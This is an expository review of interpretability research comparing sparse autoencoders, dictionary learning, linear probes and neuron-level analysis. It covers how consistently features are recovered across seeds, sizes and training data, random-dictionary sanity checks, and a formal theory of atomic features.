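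An autoencoder can fail because its decoder vectors point in the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. FISTA with a frozen dictionary separates the two errors by keeping the decoder vectors and replacing only the encoder. If the encoder were the main problem, the MCC should rise sharply.

For most autoencoders, replacing the original encoder with FISTA did not help, and the MCC was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either one. DL-FISTA, which uses the same algorithm with its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 where dictionary learning worked. FISTA finds the best sparse combination of the vectors in its dictionary, but if one of those vectors points halfway between two features, it can only measure how much of the mixture is present. The choice of λ does not explain the low MCC either. With 5,000 features, the best λ raised the MCC of some autoencoders from about 0.25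 to 0.4, while FISTA reached 0.95 with the true dictionary.

Barin Pacela and colleagues also compared the learned dictionaries directly with the true one. With 100 features, the vectors learned by DL-FISTA had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true vectors, and most autoencoders did worse. The autoencoders' vectors were about the right length, and adjusting their lengths did not help, so the error was in their directions. With 5,000 features, neither DL-FISTA nor the autoencoders found the right directions, with cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35.

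TopK autoencoders were an exception. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true one, and FISTA with this dictionary had an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. The TopK autoencoder had an MCC of only about 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, which also used 100 features. Only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. The encoder seems to have caused most of the shortfall in this case.

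A more powerful encoder may still fail on new combinations. In the test with three features, the researchers gave the encoder an extra layer with 256 units. It then recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it encoded every example of the new pair as one of the combinations from training. An encoder can therefore learn which features usually occur together, which causes errors when the combinations change.

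Two versions of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* explain the failures differently. The abstract in the proceedings of an August 2026 conference attributes them to the encoder and reports that per-sample inference helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The corrected version attributes them to the dictionary instead, but parts of its appendix still attribute them to the encoder. One passage there reports that replacing the encoder "consistently" improves results, while the main text reports no consistent gain.

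The corrected version has other inconsistencies. DL-FISTA beats the linear probe up to 500 features according to the results section, but up to 1,000 according to the conclusion. The appendix states that the advantage of TopK dictionaries disappears at larger sizes, but a caption gives them a cosine above 0.9 at every size.

None of this affects the result with the true dictionary, which shows that the features were recoverable. The case against the autoencoders' dictionaries is also fairly strong for the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, but the TopK result means that a good dictionary alone doesn't make a one-pass encoder reliable. The code and stored results for *Compositional Sparse OOD* (2026) are public, so others can check these points. No one seems to have independently replicated the work yet.

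### Results on real language models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on text classification with activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 vectors. DL-FISTA averaged 95.79% accuracy, the linear probe 95.62% and the sparse autoencoder 94.63%. DL-FISTA beat the probe by only 0.17 percentage points.

This test shows that DL-FISTA's latent values preserve enough information to classify ordinary text. It did not withhold any combinations of features, so it does not show that the latent values would be more robust than a probe to a compositional shift. Gemma's true features are unknown, so researchers cannot compute an MCC for it.

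The researchers ran similar tests on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, using autoencoders with 2,048 latents and eight datasets. They trained these autoencoders on just 50,000 tokens, whereas developers have trained autoencoders for the largest models on billions. In the caption of the Pythia results, they mistakenly name the model as Gemma. They also write that the autoencoder never beat the linear probe, but on AG News, a collection of news articles, the autoencoder scored 94.62% and the probe 94.55%.

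Per-sample inference takes a lot of computation at this scale. Each FISTA iteration multiplies by the dictionary twice, so the 200 iterations used for evaluation on Gemma need about 400 times as many multiplications as one pass through an encoder. In the artificial experiments, DL-FISTA took about as long as an autoencoder for up to 1,000 latents, but much longer beyond that. Learned versions of the algorithm can match its accuracy in 10 to 20 steps, but they depend on training data again.

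Classical methods of learning the dictionary have become more practical. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) described K-SVD, a well-known classical method, as unable to scale to large language models. Seven months later, *DB-KSVD* (2025) applied a faster version to 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and learned up to 16,384 vectors, still far fewer than the 16 million latents of the GPT-4 autoencoder. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders are easy to scale, while classical dictionary learning is better at finding consistent codes.

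Even with a perfect dictionary, FISTA could fail on new combinations, because it relies on the equation x = Az, which may hold only for combinations the network saw in training. *Beyond Decodability* reports that image models trained from scratch often have features that a linear probe can read, but lack the additive structure needed for new combinations. That structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. On a real model, a failure under a compositional shift could therefore come from the network's representation, the dictionary or the encoder. The experiments on artificial data exclude the first possibility by design.

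### One concept in different domains

A concept can also take a different form in each domain, which is a separate problem from new combinations of familiar features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answerability, meaning whether a model has the information to answer a question. In two of the datasets, SQuAD and IDK, the unanswerable questions were about something a passage did not mention. The other datasets contained yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), equations with undefined variables, and questions about the age of a well-known actor or a person with a randomly generated name.

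The researchers used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. They trained linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD examples and looked for the single latents that best predicted the label. The main comparison used each latent's score before the activation function, because many latents were inactive after it. This score is a linear function of the model's activation, so the test compared probe vectors fitted to the labels with encoder vectors that were only selected using the labels.

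On other SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%. Neither transferred reliably to other datasets. At layer 31, the probe and several latents did well on equations, but the results at layer 20 were considerably worse. A few latents matched the probe on IDK and did well on questions about actors, where the probe did badly. But the latents did badly on BoolQ.

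The probe's accuracy on the other datasets also varied widely across ten random samples of SQuAD training data, even though the probe vectors were very similar. Small differences between probe vectors can evidently matter in one domain even if they hardly matter in another. Rewording the prompt had little effect on either method.

The autoencoders did have useful latents for each domain. When Heindrich and colleagues selected latents with labels from the dataset they were testing, the best latent for each of the five datasets was more than 80% accurate. These latents were often different from the ones selected with SQuAD labels. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but elsewhere it was no better than using the best single latent.

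Heindrich and colleagues suggest that feature splitting is partly responsible. If a dictionary has separate latents for missing facts, undefined variables and unfamiliar names, researchers using SQuAD labels can identify only the first. Harmful intent also seemed to be spread over many latents, but the linear probe in that earlier test transferred almost perfectly to new jailbreaks. One difference may be that its training data was more varied and already included several jailbreaks. In the answerability study, transfer was often considerably worse after training on BoolQ, whose unanswerable questions were all of one type.

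## Do different sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network find only some of the same features. In studies where the autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights, the share of latents with a close counterpart in the other autoencoder ranged from 30% to 94%. Linear probes mostly don't depend on their starting weights, but their directions still vary with the training data and the fitting method.

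If one matrix A in the equation x = Az describes the network's features, a method that works should find A's columns from any starting point, so different autoencoders should agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its features can't be divided further. Autoencoders may disagree even if such a set exists, because training may fail to find it. They could also agree because they share an error. Absorption lowers the loss, for example, so two autoencoders could both leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short". Still, anyone who uses a latent as evidence that the network has a certain feature should at least know whether another training run would have produced that latent.

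### Different starting weights

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

The same latent can have a different number in each autoencoder, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every latent with exactly one latent in the other autoencoder and maximises the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

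The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would find.

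The overlap decreased with dictionary size and the number of active latents, and increased with training time. ReLU autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones. This helps explain the 94% figure from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which was for ReLU autoencoders of equal size on GPT-2. That study also used an easier criterion, comparing only decoder vectors.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents fail to reappear in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent in one autoencoder had a match in the other 95, again defined as a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Latents had a match about 75% of the time on average, but few were close to that figure. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

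The unstable latents, those with a match in at most 5% of the other autoencoders, were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Their descriptions also mentioned parts of words more often (39% against 11%). Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity. Removing the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

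However, the unstable latents were not just noise. Individually they rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. Different autoencoders seem to divide this region in different ways. For example, suppose that part of the activation varies equally in every direction of a three-dimensional space. One autoencoder might use the perpendicular unit vectors u, v and w and their opposites. Another might use

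(2u + 2v − w)/3, (2u − v + 2w)/3 and (−u + 2v + 2w)/3

and their opposites. These are also perpendicular unit vectors and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector of the first autoencoder. By the 0.7 rule, the two dictionaries share nothing, although neither is better than the other. A linear probe doesn't have this problem because it can read any direction in the space.

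### Larger dictionaries

A larger sparse autoencoder might contain all the latents of a smaller one plus some rarer ones. This would fit the idea of a single set of features, with the most common learned first. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this possibility by copying latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

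In a GPT-2 autoencoder with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in a smaller autoencoder with 768. Adding these latents to the smaller autoencoder reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed some features, as expected if autoencoders learn common features first.

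Other latents in the larger autoencoders resembled combinations of latents in the smaller ones. For example, one latent for "blue square" could replace separate latents for "blue" and "square". Like the earlier latent for cheerful tennis texts, it would increase sparsity without adding information.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each vector from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The parts of the "Einstein" vector included latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

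This is weaker evidence against a single set of features than it may seem, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Representation vectors can also overlap, so a network could have a separate Einstein feature whose vector partly resembles those for scientists and Germany. The paper leaves open whether canonical features exist and recommends choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

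### Less training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the percentage of latents shared with the reference.

| Model | Autoencoder | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
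|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Two autoencoders can score about equally well on the usual measures with almost no latents in common by the 0.7 rule. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference. In classification with a single latent, they scored 0.022 higher on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

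Dictionaries can still be related when the percentages are low. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents had the same partner in the reference whether they were paired by encoder or decoder vectors, but the cosines were mostly too low to count as a match. Partners with low cosines can have quite different meanings. In one ReLU example, a latent for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

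It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the lack of data, because the main comparison doesn't include a second autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens to show how well two fully trained ones would agree. The autoencoders may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same number, which would be very unlikely with independent starting weights. If the autoencoders did start from the same weights, ones with different seeds would probably agree even less.

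Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, autoencoders trained on more and more data converge to the same latents. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order. This condition fails in the earlier three-dimensional example, and whether it holds for language models is the question at issue.

### Dictionaries of random vectors

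If autoencoders score well because they have found the network's features, a dictionary of random vectors should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three baselines:

- **Random decoder:** the decoder vectors are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- **Random encoder:** the encoder vectors are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
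- **Nearly frozen decoder:** the decoder vectors start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

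| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classification accuracy, one latent | Classification accuracy, five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The nearly frozen autoencoder also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. This score is based on how well descriptions of the latents predict their activity.

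Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders. They compared the trained autoencoder with the best baseline on each test, but no single baseline did well on all of them. The random decoder was the best baseline at classification and the worst at editing. Across several models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

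The baselines also learn more than their names suggest. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn to detect concepts, and the classification test uses only the latent values. With a nearly frozen decoder, the decoder vectors can also move partway towards a feature. Suppose r is a starting vector and f is a feature's representation vector, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The decoder vector can then move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This is possible even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting vector. When they raised the required cosine with the starting vector to 0.95, which lowers the maximum cosine with the feature in this example to 0.31, the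 accuracy with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. So learned decoder directions explain little of the classification score.

The results still undermine a common argument for sparse autoencoders, that good reconstruction, clear descriptions and successful edits show an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Dictionaries that contain few or none of those features can score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend training the same baselines alongside any new design and comparing their scores on each test.

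Two random decoders would share almost no latents, so they would fail a comparison across seeds. Even if two nearly frozen latents with unrelated starting vectors both moved as far as possible towards the same feature, their cosine would be only 0.36. Fully trained autoencoders share far more latents than either case would produce, so training must move many of their latents to directions determined by the activations rather than the starting weights. The network may not use all of these directions.

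Some designs also did better than others in the researchers' tests on artificial data. The recovery rate of 9% or less mentioned earlier applies to three of the four designs. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the features in the same test, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. But on Gemma-2-2B, the baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other designs.

### Are probe directions any more stable?

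Fitting a linear probe with a penalty on the length of its vector is a convex problem with one solution, so every seed leads to the same vector if the data and settings are the same. This doesn't hold for attention probes, because their two vectors interact.

A reproducible direction can still be the wrong one. In the tennis example, if every tennis text in the sample is cheerful and no other text is, the only activations are (1.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). The correct tennis probe, b₁ = (1, −0.75), and the cheerfulness probe, b₂ = (0, 1.25), both give 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Both are therefore perfect on this sample, although the angle between them is 127 degrees (cosine −0.6). Regression with a very small penalty always returns almost exactly their average, (0.5, 0.25). This vector also separates the sample perfectly, but it gives 0.5 both for a gloomy text about tennis and for a cheerful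 text about something else.

Probe directions also vary with the sample of texts, even when the sample is representative. Suppose that activations have d dimensions and vary equally in all of them, and that the class means are δ standard deviations apart. If two researchers each compute a difference of means from their own n examples per class, the expected cosine between their vectors is about

δ² / (δ² + 2d/n).

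The term 2d/n is the squared length of the sampling error, and errors from separate samples are nearly perpendicular. With d = 3,500, δ = 6 and n = 100, the cosine between the two probes is 0.34. They would count as different features under the 0.7 rule for latents, yet each is about 96% accurate. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine rises to 0.84 and the accuracy to 99.7%. These figures are only an illustration, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

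The answerability tests showed that similar vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour either. The choice of fitting method adds variation even with unlimited data. Researchers seem to have studied the stability of probe directions much less systematically than that of latents.

### Neurons as the units

Another option is to study the network's own neurons, the units in a layer that each compute a single number. Neurons don't depend on an autoencoder's seed, dictionary size or training data. Researchers had largely given up on them as units of analysis because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, which the researchers attributed to superposition.

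Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped to develop that explanation, now rejects it in an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand 2% to 4% of the poles.

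Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now believes that a well-known neuron in an image model, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

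Cammarata compares this with a 2023 OpenAI project he started, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay on his blog, thezvi, objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. He considers the work important but overstated, and quotes an observer who noticed that the most enthusiastic reactions came from outside interpretability research. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentage depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts and on what the auditor considers "one thing".

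The 90% estimate would be more convincing with a control like the random dictionaries. About 30% of the latents with random encoder vectors had interpretability scores above 0.7, so a clear description alone is weak evidence that a unit is special. Auditors could examine a mix of neurons and random directions from the same layers without knowing which were which. Finding one main job much less often in the random directions would support Cammarata's view. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which the next section discusses, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg propose other tests of what counts as a feature.

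Even if most neurons have one function, a concept that a researcher wants to detect may involve many of them. Cammarata, for example, thinks deception probably consists of smaller parts that researchers can discover only by looking inside the network. To get a single score for deception, they would still have to combine the activity of many neurons, as a linear probe does.

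## Can one theory cover both methods?

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a layer could have a single set of features even though autoencoders trained on it often learn different latents. Under their theory, each autoencoder recovers the features most common in its training data, and larger autoencoders recover more features. Their theorems cover dictionaries, not linear probes, but the same assumptions imply where a probe and a latent should agree.

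### The postulate

The theory starts from one postulate. For every input, the activation satisfies x = Az exactly. The matrix A has M columns of length 1, one for each atom, and z has at most K nonzero entries, none of them negative. There must also be a fixed γ above zero such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two lists with K nonzero entries each differ in at most 2K places, so this condition ensures that different lists never produce the same activation.

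The three colours fail the condition if a mixture can contain two of them. With K = 2, v can have up to four nonzero entries, so it can consist of equal amounts of red, green and blue, which add up to zero. The activation still determined the mixture in that example, but only because amounts can't be negative.

Under the postulate, some function can compute the atom values from the activation, but that function may be nonlinear. A linear readout can need many more dimensions than a nonlinear one, so the postulate alone doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read an atom.

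### Can another dictionary describe the same activations?

Suppose another dictionary B also reproduces every activation exactly. It has m vectors, uses at most k of them at a time, and satisfies the same condition with k in place of K. According to the uniqueness theorem:

- k is at least K.
- If m = M and k = K, then B is A with its columns in a different order, and the feature values match too.
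- If m is smaller than M, then k is at least 2K.

So a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The Einstein latent from the previous section is an example. Suppose science, Germany and Einstein have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each text contains only one of the three, so K = 1. A dictionary with only science and Germany can still rebuild the Einstein vector from those two, but a text about Einstein then needs two active features instead of one. Einstein counts as an atom in the theory because a separate feature for it keeps descriptions short, even though its vector is a mixture of the other two.

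The proof has three steps:

1. Take any K atoms. B has only finitely many sets of k vectors, so if the K atoms occur together with enough different values, one of these sets must be able to rebuild all their combinations. K independent directions require at least K vectors, so k ≥ K.
2. If the two dictionaries have the same size and the same sparsity, each set of K atoms corresponds to one set of K vectors in B. Two sets of atoms that share only tennis correspond to two sets in B that share only one vector, which must be the tennis vector.
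3. If k is below 2K, link each atom to the vectors in B that rebuild it. Any group of up to 2K atoms has at least as many linked vectors as atoms, and any group of up to K atoms has at most 2K − 1. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that every atom can then have its own partner in B, so m can't be smaller than M.

A related theorem shows that the cost of a smaller dictionary is usually much higher. For almost every choice of representation vectors, an exact dictionary with more than d vectors needs

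k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M.

With d = 3,072, a dictionary with 10% fewer vectors than A would need at least 309 active features for some inputs.

The uniqueness theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur together in some inputs, with values that vary freely. It therefore doesn't apply when one atom implies another. For example, any input that is the word "short" also starts with S.

### Which atoms does a small dictionary recover?

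A real autoencoder probably has far fewer latents than the network has atoms, and it reconstructs imperfectly. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms ranked below the top m. A dictionary with m vectors recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

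An atom is recovered if one decoder vector has a cosine close to 1 with the atom's vector, and that decoder vector's latent detects the atom with an F1 close to 1. The constant C depends on how close to 1 these scores must be, on K and on properties of the data, but not on m or M.

The theorem assumes that the dictionary uses the right number of active latents, K, and that its loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the values of active atoms vary continuously between 0 and 1. Unlike the uniqueness theorem, it doesn't require every combination to occur.

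The proof begins with a dictionary that contains exactly the m most common atoms. Its loss is at most K · T(m), so a trained dictionary with nearly the lowest possible loss must also accurately reconstruct inputs with common atoms. Suppose K = 2 and the dictionary accurately reconstructs texts about tennis in Paris. The condition on the dictionary prevents similar activations from having very different codes, so the dictionary cannot use many different pairs of latents for these texts, each covering a small range of values. One pair must therefore span nearly the same plane as the tennis and Paris atoms. Likewise, for texts about tennis in Rome, one pair must span nearly the same plane as the tennis and Rome atoms. The two pairs of atoms share only tennis, so the two pairs of latents share only one latent, which must point nearly along the tennis atom.

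The guarantee covers few atoms. If frequency falls as i^−α, where i is an atom's rank and α is above 1, then T(m) falls as m^(1−α), and the number of guaranteed atoms grows as

m^(1−1/α).

Ignoring constants, with α = 2, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover √4,096 = 64 atoms, or 1.6% of its size. A dictionary of 131,072 is guaranteed to recover only about 362. With α = 1.5, the guarantee for 4,096 latents drops to 16, and as α approaches 1, it stops growing with dictionary size. The frequencies of English words fall roughly as rank to the power −1, so α might be close to 1 for atoms too.

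Ignoring constants also makes the condition look easier to meet. With K = 32, the steps of the published proof give a C above 10^2,900, even with the most favourable values for everything else. (The paper doesn't state this figure.) The condition then holds only if the omitted atoms practically never occur. The true constant may be much smaller, and autoencoders recovered a far larger share of the atoms in simulations. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect autoencoders to find common atoms first, but we can't use it to predict how many a real autoencoder will find.

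The researchers proved restricted versions of the theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They have published formal versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

### Parents and children

Many features come in hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "dog" implies a parent such as "pet". The hierarchical version of the theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A dictionary recovers all three features of a family if the parent's frequency is at least C · T(m/3), with m/3 rounded down and T now summed over the less common families. m is divided by three because each family needs three latents.

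Here the theorem guarantees only that the latents are active on the right inputs, because their vectors are no longer unique. For any λ ≥ 0,

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λa_pet).

The right-hand side uses a different vector for "dog" and a different value for "pet", but it gives the same activation with the same two active features, so the activations can't determine λ.

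Setting λ to −1 gives absorption. The pet latent then has the value z_pet − z_dog, and the dog latent's vector becomes a_dog + a_pet. If both features have the value 1 whenever they are present, the pet latent is inactive on every text about dogs, so one fewer latent is active. The theorem assumes that the child's value is sometimes larger than the parent's. The pet latent would then have to be negative, which rules out this solution. This assumption may be wrong for properties that are simply present or absent, such as the first letters for which Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

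Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain splitting with a less formal model, in which small autoencoders learn "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. If an autoencoder has only one latent for "pet", "dog" and "cat", that latent will point mostly along "pet", with a little of "dog" and "cat", and will be active for all pets. With two latents, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, one latent can again represent "pet" in general.

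This pattern appeared for words starting with "a" in autoencoders trained on a Google embedding model. The table shows what share of the words in each of three groups activated the "starts with a" latent.

| Latents in the autoencoder | Active at once | Words with "ab" | Words with "ap" | Words with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

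However, the largest autoencoder also had four times as many active latents as the smaller ones. When the researchers gave the smaller ones 128 active latents too, the splitting disappeared. The parent latent may therefore have returned more because of the extra active latents than because of the extra size. This agrees with the earlier finding that absorption is more common in autoencoders with fewer active latents.

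Molecules could also explain why some latents have several meanings. In an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, one latent responded both to the word "transform" and to a question about the robots in the Transformers films. In the autoencoder with 131,072 latents, separate latents responded to the films, electrical transformers and transformations in geometry.

### Three tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small autoencoder will have matches in all larger ones, that autoencoders trained on different data will share latents, and that large autoencoders will recover both parents and children. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which convert each text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on vectors for about 90 million texts.

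To test persistence, they paired latents one-to-one across autoencoders and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors was at least 0.7. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger autoencoder. The last column of the table shows how many latents had a match in an autoencoder of the same size trained with a different seed.

| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched with another seed, Gemini |
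|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent autoencoder had a match in all five larger autoencoders. This is high, given that 13% of the Gemini latents had no match even when only the seed changed. At 32,768 latents, the seed seems to be the main obstacle to matching, since persistence across sizes is only 6 percentage points lower than agreement between seeds.

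Matching latents by the correlation of their activity gave slightly lower persistence at 4,096 latents (59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron), as did allowing the smaller autoencoder 128 active latents (58.7% and 63.6%). Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. A latent's frequency predicted its persistence with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the autoencoders with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, but less well in the smallest ones.

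To test the second prediction, the researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. One comparison was between a collection of datasets built from Wikipedia and a collection of datasets from other sources. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an autoencoder trained on another collection. At most 15% of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, had a match, with a median of 1%. Again, latents that were common in both collections matched more often.

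Principal components are a fairly weak baseline, because they depend directly on the variance in each collection and are poor at separating features even within a single collection. But the comparison shows that the agreement between autoencoders doesn't arise simply because the collections have similar overall variation.

The third test used hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, the researchers chose the best latent and threshold on half of the data and measured F1 on the other half. At every level of every hierarchy, the average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This contradicts the view that larger dictionaries simply replace general latents with specific ones. But the largest autoencoders offered more candidates for each category and had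 more active latents, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The results for cities also depended on the wording of the input. No autoencoder reliably detected the continent until the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the name alone. A missing latent may therefore mean that the embedding didn't contain the feature in that context, even if the model has learned the answer.

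### What the theory implies for probes

None of these three tests compared the latents with linear probes. The predictions in the table are inferences from the theory, not claims by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg.

| Concept | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Common atom | Both methods detect it | Tested on artificial data, where both did well but probes did better |
| Rare atom | A probe detects it, but the autoencoder may have no latent for it | Not tested directly |
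| Combination of atoms | A probe often needs one vector, an autoencoder several latents | Consistent with the results on harmful intent and neutrinos |
| Concept without labels | Only an autoencoder can suggest it | Mixed, with success on headlines and speeches but not in the auditing game |

The prediction for common atoms also requires enough dimensions to keep interference low, both for a probe and for a one-pass encoder.

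Probes should do better than autoencoders on rare atoms. A researcher can collect more labelled examples of a rare atom to train a probe, but an autoencoder with 131,072 latents could cover at most 13% of a million atoms, even if every latent matched a different one. The auditing agents' failure to find a latent for reward-model bias fits this prediction, but it was a single case, and nobody knows whether that concept is an atom. A direct test would compare the F1 scores of the probe and the best latent for each concept, across concepts of different frequencies.

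A linear probe can detect some combinations of features, such as "any of these 20 sports" in the earlier example, but not all of them. It can't detect "tennis or a cheerful tone, but not both", because the activations with exactly one of the two features (a₁ and a₂) have the same midpoint as those with neither or both (0 and a₁ + a₂), so no plane separates the two pairs.

The theory also distinguishes a parent atom from a combination of atoms. If "sport" is an atom in its own right, a large enough autoencoder with the right number of active latents should have a latent for it, and the probe's advantage over the best single latent should shrink. If the network stores only the individual sports, adding latents shouldn't reduce that advantage. Researchers could test this by measuring the advantage for the same concept at several autoencoder sizes.

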